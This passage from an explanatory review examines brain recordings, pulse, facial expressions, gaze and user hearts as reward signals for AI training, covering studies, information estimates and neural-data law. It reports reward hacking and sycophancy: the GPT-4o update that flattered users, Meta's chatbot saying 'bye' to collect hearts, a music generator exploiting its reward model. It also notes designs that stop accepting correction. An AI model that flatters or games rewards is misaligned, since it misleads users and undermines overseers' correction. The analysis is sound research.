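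The comparison was with the first image, so it doesn't show how much the EEG contributed. If every new image had an independent 65% chance of pleasing the viewer, a single retry would raise the success rate to 88%. A fairer baseline would rewrite the prompt the same number of times without using the EEG. *MindPilot* presents a related system that uses EEG to search for images that produce a chosen brain response, and also describes EEG feedback as noisy.

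### Driving and music

The best result for brain signals as a reward comes from driving. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, researchers recorded EEG from 20 people in a realistic driving simulator. They trained a network to predict a feature of the brain's response, then used its predictions as part of the reward for a simulated self-driving car in emergency-braking scenarios, so the network works like an ordinary reward model. The EEG-based version did better on every measure than one using a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on people's stated preferences, under the same conditions.

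Emergency braking suits EEG unusually well because it involves one clear event at a known time and a fast reaction. Some of the advantage may come from having a signal at the right instant, which a driver's foot on the brake pedal could also provide. Still, brain signals beat stated preferences for training a policy in this direct comparison, and the studies of text and images report no similar result.

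The music study turned out differently. Neupane, Maharjan and colleagues, in *Brainwave Entrainment via Generative Audio Models*, wanted to generate relaxing music. They recorded 49 people listening to 43 tracks through a headband with one electrode on the forehead, and measured alpha waves, a rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles per second that is associated with calm wakefulness. The reward for a track was the relative change in alpha power from when the listener sat in silence with eyes closed:

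$$r = \frac{\alpha_{\text{music}} - \alpha_{\text{silence}}}{\alpha_{\text{silence}}}$$

A reward model learned to predict this from the audio, and the team used it to fine-tune MusicGen, a music generator. During training, the predicted reward rose from about −3 to 9. Listeners' alpha power fell with music from both the original model and the trained one. It fell somewhat less with the trained model's music, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.381$).

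This closely resembles the gap between proxy and gold scores in the earlier reward model experiments. The reward model had only 43 distinct scores to learn from, because every seven-second clip inherited the score of its whole track, and its error was much higher on new clips than on familiar ones. A policy could easily find music that the model overrated. The listening test may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. Even a clear success would have shown only that music can raise alpha waves, and a listener can be calm without liking the music.

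### Brain activity as something to imitate

Some researchers use recordings to shape how a network represents the world, the third of Adam Marblestone's ways of using the brain. Gallo Aquino and colleagues did this with their 371 neurons. The patients had to remember which of several pictures was the current target and accept or reject each picture as it appeared. The researchers compressed the neural activity into seven numbers, then trained a small network to do the same task while making its internal activity resemble the patients'. The network reached 98.7% accuracy, compared with 96.7% without the brain data. A network trained with random numbers in place of the brain data did worse than one trained with no extra signal.

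A second test used EEG from nine people driving in virtual reality. A network that compresses and rebuilds street images had about 10% less error when its internal activity also had to match the EEG. Gallo Aquino and colleagues caution that brain data might help partly by acting as structured noise, which can stop a network from memorising its training examples. The seven numbers are also unlabelled, so although they may help a network remember a target, nobody could use them to request a specific change, such as less cringe.

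Another group tried something closer to alignment, using fMRI scans of people as they read about harmful, impure or neutral acts and rated how moral the acts were. The group fine-tuned four older BERT-type language models to predict activity across 1,024 brain areas, hoping this would improve the models' scores on a written test of everyday moral judgement. About 450 training runs produced no consistent improvement. One model gained 2.5 points on the standard questions and about 1 on harder ones, which was within the margin of error.

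That is only weak evidence against the idea, because the fine-tuned models didn't become any better at predicting brain activity either, so they hadn't really learned from the brain data. The group had also struggled with the scans, which can contain over 200,000 measurements per image, including some of the subjects' eyes and skulls.

A 2024 roadmap on neuroscience and AI safety makes the wider case for this work. It argues that people are the only known example of general intelligence, and that they cope fairly well with unfamiliar situations, explore without too much danger, understand what others mean and cooperate. If those abilities depend on the brain's architecture and learning rules, copying parts of the brain might make AI safer. The roadmap considers fine-tuning on brain data alongside other routes, including imitating the brain's structure, building more robust senses and movement,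 and using neuroscientists' methods to look inside neural networks.

*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) describes training on brain data as a form of process supervision, meaning feedback on how a model reaches its answers and not only on the answers. The hope is that the model would then rely less on shortcuts that happen to work in training. The main bottleneck is data, because a single large model of brain activity needs tens of thousands of hours of recordings from many people and devices. Zhang and colleagues' ten participants produced about 15 hours in total. The moral-judgement project also shows that having the data isn't enough if the model can't learn from it.

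### What the decoders decode

Byrnes imagined a list of separate reactions. The table shows how far the experiments are from that.

| Study | What the brain data provided | Model trained on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (both robot studies) | Error or no error | Yes, a simulated arm |
| Santaniello and colleagues | Two or three levels of performance | No |
| Harada and Oseki | Which of two sentences is more positive | Yes, GPT-2-large |
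| *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* | Which of two answers is better | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Satisfied or not | No |
| *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling* | One response to a driving scene | Yes, a simulated car |
| Neupane and colleagues | Strength of one brain rhythm | Yes, a music generator |
| Gallo Aquino and colleagues | Many unnamed dimensions | Yes, two small networks |
| The moral-judgement project | Activity in 1,024 brain areas | Yes, four language models |

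The studies in the last two rows have many dimensions but no way to tell which ones people would want more of. The other studies reduce the brain data to one score, so none of them tests whether separate reactions such as amusement and disgust would train a better model than approval alone. Zhang and colleagues propose decoding mental effort, confidence and pleasantness as future work, and Harada and Oseki list the lack of several dimensions as a limitation.

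### How much a decoded judgement is worth

We can put the noise in these decoders on the same scale as a typed rating. Suppose a decoder answers yes or no, the two answers are equally common, and it is right with probability $a$ in both cases. The information it gives about the person's true answer is

$$I = 1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

At 75% accuracy, this is $1 - 0.311 - 0.5$, or about 0.19 bits.

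| Feedback | Bits per judgement |
|---|---:|
| Decoder, 60% accurate | 0.03 |
| Decoder, 75% accurate | 0.19 |
| Decoder, 80.7% accurate (Zhang and colleagues' best) | 0.29 |
| Decoder, 90% accurate | 0.53 |
| Yes-or-no button | at most 1.0 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | at most 2.8 |

A typed seven-point rating can therefore hold about 15 times as much information as a decoded judgement at 75% accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' sessions, each person judged 130 images in an hour and a half, which at 0.29 bits per image comes to about 38 bits of decoded feedback. Their button presses could have carried 130 bits, and ratings from 1 to 7 could have carried up to 365.

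This comparison slightly favors ratings, since 2.8 bits is the most a rating can carry and real ratings are noisy. One InstructGPT contractor's choice carried only about 0.15 bits about another's. But a decoder adds its own errors to the person's. If it reads one contractor's choice with 75% accuracy, and contractors agree 72.6% of the time, its output matches a second contractor's choice 61% of the time. The output then carries about 0.04 bits about the second contractor's choice, a quarter of what the first contractor's actual choice carried.

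The calculation also assumes that good and bad actions are equally common. If only 5% of a robot's actions are errors, a decoder with 75% accuracy raises about six false alarms for every error it correctly detects, and each judgement provides 0.04 bits of information. A policy makes fewer errors as it improves, so the feedback becomes less informative when the remaining mistakes are hardest to find.

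For the same reason, the value of EEG depends on what information the system already has. Harada and Oseki's text-only decoder was 79.3% accurate, or 0.26 bits by the formula. With EEG it reached 82.9%, or 0.34 bits, so by this rough measure the EEG added about 0.08 bits per pair.

### What could reverse the comparison

Brain recordings could still provide more information than ratings, because a person can react many times while reading one answer but gives it only one rating. If a decoder could extract 0.19 bits from each of 20 sentences, and the reactions were independent, the total would be 3.8 bits, more than a seven-point rating can hold. The recordings would also show where in the answer each reaction occurred, and this kind of detail helped a lot in Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment. EEG is fast enough to track reactions sentence by sentence, unlike fNIRS.

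Combining recordings from several people also improves accuracy. If five people read the same answer and the decoder is right 75% of the time for each, a majority vote is right 90% of the time. This works only when the errors are independent. A decoder that misreads surprise as disapproval will make the same error with all five readers whenever an answer contains a surprising fact, so adding readers won't correct it.

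Once someone has read an answer, pressing a button takes about a second, while fitting a cap with 64 electrodes and calibrating a decoder takes much longer. This weakens the argument that brain recordings save effort. If many people already wore sensors for another reason, such as in headphones, collecting their reactions would take almost no extra effort. Brain recordings would also be worth having for people who can't press a button because of conditions such as motor neurone disease, since even 0.19 bits of information is much better than none.

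The original appeal of brain recordings was access to reactions people can't report, which typed ratings don't capture. Fifteen independent reactions, each decoded as present or absent with 75% accuracy, would give 2.8 bits, the same as a perfect seven-point rating. In practice they would give less, because reactions overlap and some, such as disgust, are rare. But they would provide information about 15 different things that no number of overall quality ratings would supply.

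It is hard to check that the decoder works. If people can report a reaction, developers can ask them for it and may not need the recording, but if people can't report it, there are no labels to calibrate the decoder against. Comments on Long's post suggested calibrating on material that provokes a known reaction. That decoder might not work on ordinary answers, since the brain's responses to a picture of rotting food and to a faintly sleazy paragraph may have little in common. Developers could test a decoder by checking whether its scores predict something that a person's rating doesn't, such as whether they come back to the assistant a week later or change their mind about the answer. None of these experiments tried such a test.

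## Immediate reactions and considered judgement

Steven Byrnes wondered whether skin conductance and fleeting facial expressions might work better than brain recordings, and such signals are easier to collect. A webcam can estimate where someone is looking and which facial muscles are moving. Fear diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, so the pulse in a fingertip shrinks. It also causes sweating, which makes the skin conduct electricity better. But even a perfectly measured reaction may be a poor guide to what someone wants from an AI system.

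### Pulse and facial expression as rewards

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, had four people drive a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes each, with a pulse sensor on one finger. They then trained a network to look at the view from the car and predict the size of the driver's pulse, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. A self-driving agent learned from a mixture of two rewards:

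$$\hat{r} = \lambda r + (1 - \lambda)\tilde{r}$$

Here $r$ is an ordinary reward, such as the car's speed, and $\tilde{r}$ is the predicted pulse. A crash ended the run and subtracted 10 points. The predicted pulse was meant to warn the agent earlier, since a driver gets nervous before hitting a wall.

A suitable mixture of the two rewards worked better than either alone on all three tasks: keeping up speed, travelling far and reaching a goal. With the pulse reward alone, the car stayed safe by barely moving. Starting with only the pulse reward and phasing it out helped the car avoid crashes for longer than the best fixed mixture did. The pulse reward also worked better than a reward based on the distance to the nearest wall.

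It is less clear how much the drivers' pulse recordings contributed. The main runs used the network trained on the driver whose pulse was hardest to predict. Its typical error was 0.19, compared with 0.34 for random guesses. If those guesses were spread evenly from 0 to 1, always guessing 0.5 would have had an error of about 0.18. McDuff and Kapoor got similar results with the other drivers' networks, but training one on shuffled pulse recordings would have been a better test.

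*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used the facial reactions of people watching an AI agent as feedback. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's score. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

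A network learned to infer the reward for an event from facial and head movements alone. It ranked the three kinds of event better than chance on recordings it hadn't trained on. When the six researchers tried the same task by eye, only one did clearly better than chance.

Ten new people then watched a taxi that adjusted its driving to their facial expressions. In nine of the ten sessions, it did better than a taxi that moved at random. Random driving is easy to beat, but in seven sessions the taxi also ended up favouring a ranking of events that led to the best driving. An adapted version of the network could rank a robot's attempts to sort recycling, so what it had learned was not specific to taxis.

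In *FERGI* (Feng, Ma and de Sa, 2023), 33 people looked at 2,827 AI-generated images in front of a webcam, then rated and ranked them. Predictions of which of two images a person preferred were 59.4% accurate from the face alone and 65.8% from three existing reward models combined. Using both raised accuracy to 68.6%, even for people whose faces the system hadn't learned from.

The study also offers some evidence for separate reactions. People tended to raise their cheeks and the corners of their mouths at images they called amusing, and to lower their brows and wrinkle their noses at disgusting ones. But each movement was only weakly correlated with the overall rating, and the strongest correlation was −0.18, for lowered brows. Smiling had a correlation of 0.08 with the rating and 0.14 with how far the rating was from the middle of the scale, so people smiled at some terrible images as well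 as good ones. The researchers did not train an image generator on these reactions.

### Eye movements and the mouse

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, added predicted eye movements, such as how long readers look at each word, to ordinary reward models. Networks trained on recordings of people reading made these predictions from the text. With one version of Llama 3, accuracy on HelpSteer2's preferences rose from 54.7% to 62.3%. The predictions may help a reward model identify which words matter, but they cannot show how a particular rater reacted, because nobody tracked the raters' eyes.

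For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) paid people online to question chatbots about unfamiliar topics while a website recorded their mouse movements and used a webcam to estimate where they were looking. The data included 695 comparisons between two answers. The team trained models to predict which answer people had chosen, then used the predictions to train eight small language models with direct preference optimization. In the table, the gain is the increase in the score an AI judge gave on a scale from 1 to 10.

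| What the preference model used | Accuracy | Gain after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text of the question and answers | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Gaze and text lengths | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Mouse and text lengths | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Gaze, mouse and text lengths | 64.2% | 0.19 |

Adding gaze to the mouse data improved the predictions but roughly halved the gain from training. Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so part of that difference could be due to chance. But Chang and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to noise in the gaze data. An extra signal can therefore improve a reward model's predictions without producing a better policy.

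The accuracy figures for gaze and mouse are probably too high, because the team chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons it tested on. Without that selection, accuracy was 60.7%. Training directly on people's stated choices gave a gain of only 0.11, but the training method was different, so this doesn't show that mouse movements are better feedback than choices. The model used to interpret the mouse movements was also trained on those same choices.

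This approach also gives up the main convenience of a reward model, because somebody has to read each new answer before the model can score it. McDuff and Kapoor avoided that problem by predicting the reaction from the scene, but a policy could then find scenes where the prediction was wrong.

### Wanting, liking and approving

Suppose a user describes a mole that has changed shape and asks whether she should worry. A good assistant says that it could be skin cancer and that a doctor should look at it this week. She frowns and wishes she had heard something else. A month later, after a doctor has removed an early melanoma, she thinks it was the best answer a chatbot has ever given her.

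Her reactions to this answer and two worse ones might look like this:

| Answer | Wants to keep reading | Likes it at the time | Approves on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "See a doctor this week" | No | No | Yes |
| "It's almost certainly nothing" | No | Yes | No |
| A long series of frightening patient stories | Yes | No | No |

Wanting is the pull towards something, liking is the pleasure of having it, and approving on reflection is judging it good after having time to think and knowing the consequences. Neuroscientists have separated wanting and liking in animals. Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine would starve beside food, yet still made their usual facial expressions of pleasure when given sugar on their tongues. Stimulating part of the hypothalamus made other rats eat more without showing more pleasure.

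Bodily signals capture some of these responses better than others. Reading time and gaze mostly show attention, which is closer to wanting than to approval. Facial expressions may show liking. Pulse and skin conductance rise with arousal, so they can look similar in fear and excitement. None of these signals directly shows what the user will think in a month. For the question about the mole, a worse answer would probably score higher on all of them.

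In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav (2021) doubts that better access to the brain would solve this. According to niplav, the brain seems unlikely to clearly separate what people value for its own sake from what they value as a means to something else, at least in a form that an AI system could use.

Considered judgement has limits too. The user doesn't have good grounds to approve of the warning until she knows whether it was right, and the paid raters who train a model usually never find out. Raters can still improve their judgement by looking up the symptoms or asking a doctor, but research can't improve an immediate reaction such as a quickening pulse. Immediate reactions are better evidence when the output is meant to produce them, as with a joke or a piece of music.

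### Matching a signal to a meaning

Bodily signals, like brain signals, come without labels. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Timing makes the signals harder to interpret, because people react both before and after an event they expect, and some expressions last less than half a second.

Cui's team interpreted facial reactions by matching them to events whose value to the viewer was known. They could safely assume that people whose pay depended on a taxi disliked seeing it crash. But this works only when researchers already know what people want, and nobody knows in advance how much a given reader values tact over bluntness.

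Feng's team matched facial movements to what people said they felt. A system trained this way inherits the weaknesses of self-report that bodily signals were supposed to avoid, including the halo effect. Using material with a known effect doesn't fully solve this problem, because researchers usually know a film clip is embarrassing from what earlier viewers said.

A decoder can still be more accurate than the individual reports it learned from. Random mistakes, such as sometimes ticking "amused" instead of "surprised", tend to cancel out over many examples. Systematic mistakes that people share don't, so if nobody admits to enjoying flattery, the decoder will learn to label that enjoyment as something else.

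The most valuable cases, where a rater's expression and rating disagree, are therefore the hardest to learn from. Suppose a rater says that an answer was fine but looks uncomfortable. She may be polite or unaware of her discomfort, in which case her expression provides information missing from her rating. Or she might have been frowning at a noise outside. Calibration treats her report as the truth, so any discomfort the decoder detects counts as an error, and the decoder learns to ignore it.

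A commenter on *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* worried that people's accounts of themselves may be self-deceptive in ways they would not want corrected. When sensor readings from a person's body conflict with what the person says, somebody has to decide which to believe, because adding more sensors won't resolve the conflict.

### The GPT-4o update

Developers have already trained on immediate reactions at a huge scale, using buttons instead of sensors. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished.

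The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback probably increased the flattery further, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

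This can happen even if nobody changes the main reward. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 7, while the thumbs reward gives them 4 and 9. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs reward 20%, the flattering answer scores higher overall, with 7.4 against 7.2 for the honest one.

Adding a feedback channel can therefore be unsafe even when the channel contains real information, because it reduces the influence of the other channels. Developers have to test the combination, because changes can look beneficial individually, as OpenAI had found with each of its own.

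The checks before release also relied partly on immediate reactions. In trials with a small number of users, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, who had spent longer with it, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

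This case is only indirect evidence about bodily signals, because clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down is deliberate. A user can enjoy a compliment, decide that it was undeserved and click thumbs-down. People smile with less time for second thoughts, so a reward based on smiles could favour flattery even more. But excessive praise makes many people cringe, including some who would still click thumbs-up. If a sensor could detect cringing reliably, using that signal might have reduced the flattery. OpenAI's account also doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes.

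### What happened when Meta rewarded hearts

Meta ran a more controlled experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The reward came from hearts, which users of its chatbot could add to a message by pressing and holding it. The researchers call this an implicit signal, although adding a heart is also a deliberate act. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They compared three versions of the chatbot on real users.

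| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The trained model learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't ending the conversation. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

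The signal had passed sensible checks. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. But none of those ten versions had been trained on hearts, so the correlation couldn't show what would happen once a model was.

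Only about one message in a thousand also received a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Most messages without a heart were probably fine, yet the reward model learned from them as negative examples. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies this lack of definite negatives as a general problem. It also identifies selection bias, since people who react may differ from people who don't. A camera that records every user would miss fewer reactions, but a blank face would still be hard to interpret.

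### Reactions as something to provoke

The best argument for involuntary signals is that raters have less control over them. A tired rater can click through a hundred comparisons without reading them, but her eye movements would show it. Someone who finds a chatbot's tone creepy may be too polite to say so, or unable to explain why. People also can't easily control their pulse to please an employer. Faces are easier to control, and Cui and colleagues warn that people who know a system is monitoring them could fake expressions to manipulate it.

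Rewarding a system for people's reactions is risky because it gives the system an incentive to cause them. McDuff and Kapoor describe an earlier study that trained a sketch generator on people's smiles, after which its sketches drew more positive expressions from viewers. That was the purpose of the study, and it is harmless with sketches, but the same process could lead a general assistant to produce jokes instead of answers. An assistant rewarded for reading time might learn to write cliffhangers, and one rewarded for a calm pulse might avoid bad news, much as the simulated car avoided walls by barely moving.

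Meta's chatbot really did get more hearts, whereas the music generator trained on brain waves exploited errors in its reward model. A test on listeners revealed the music generator's failure, but a test that counted only hearts would have made the chatbot look successful. Developers could see the chatbot's problem only by measuring something else, such as helpfulness.

Separate scores could help a developer notice amusement rising while considered approval falls. But detailed scores give the policy more precise information about what influences people. niplav notes that even a system that could read from the brain but not write to it would learn about human psychology more quickly. A comment on Robert Long's post adds that some designs for learning human values stop accepting correction once they can predict a person accurately, since the correction no longer gives them new information.

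Developers can limit the pressure to provoke reactions. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. Another approach, based on McDuff and Kapoor's fading reward, would rely on reactions early in training and shift to considered judgements later, though nobody in these studies tried it with a language model.

A system can also respond to reactions without training on them. Feng, Fleig and colleagues (2026), in *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring*, gave AI tutors either a description of a student's facial expression or an image of it at its peak. The tutors responded more empathetically to the expressions without being retrained. The students were simulated, using videos of real faces, so the study doesn't show that anyone learned more. A tutor used this way can detect confusion and explain again, but it has no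 training incentive to make the student smile because it isn't rewarded for the student's reactions.

### Consent and legal protection

Raters in a study can agree to wear a sensor, but Chang's team warned that work like theirs might encourage companies to track people without asking. The team itself asked for consent, stored no video and removed workers' identities before releasing the data. Cui and colleagues worry about systems that monitor people's reactions to advertisements or political messages, infer their beliefs and use those beliefs to make the messages more persuasive.

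McDuff and Kapoor note that a camera can measure the pulse without touching the skin, so someone who consents to gaze tracking by webcam may also be revealing their heart rate.

New laws on neural data protect brain recordings better than they protect most of these signals. California's SB 1223, in force since January 2025, treats data from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system as sensitive, but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. It covers an EEG recording but probably not a smile or a mouse movement. Pulse and skin conductance are harder to classify, because nerves control both but the sensors measure blood and sweat. The law mainly lets people limit how companies use such data, and doesn't generally require companies to get permission first.

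Colorado's 2024 law also names neural data, but covers it only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. The law would usually not cover neural data used to train a reward model. Chile went further in 2021 by adding protection for brain activity to its constitution, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, whatever type of sensor collects the data, except for medical or safety reasons. Paid raters are at work, so a European company that inferred their amusement or disgust from their faces could break the law. The ban doesn't cover someone chatting with an assistant at home, although the EU's general rules on personal data still apply.
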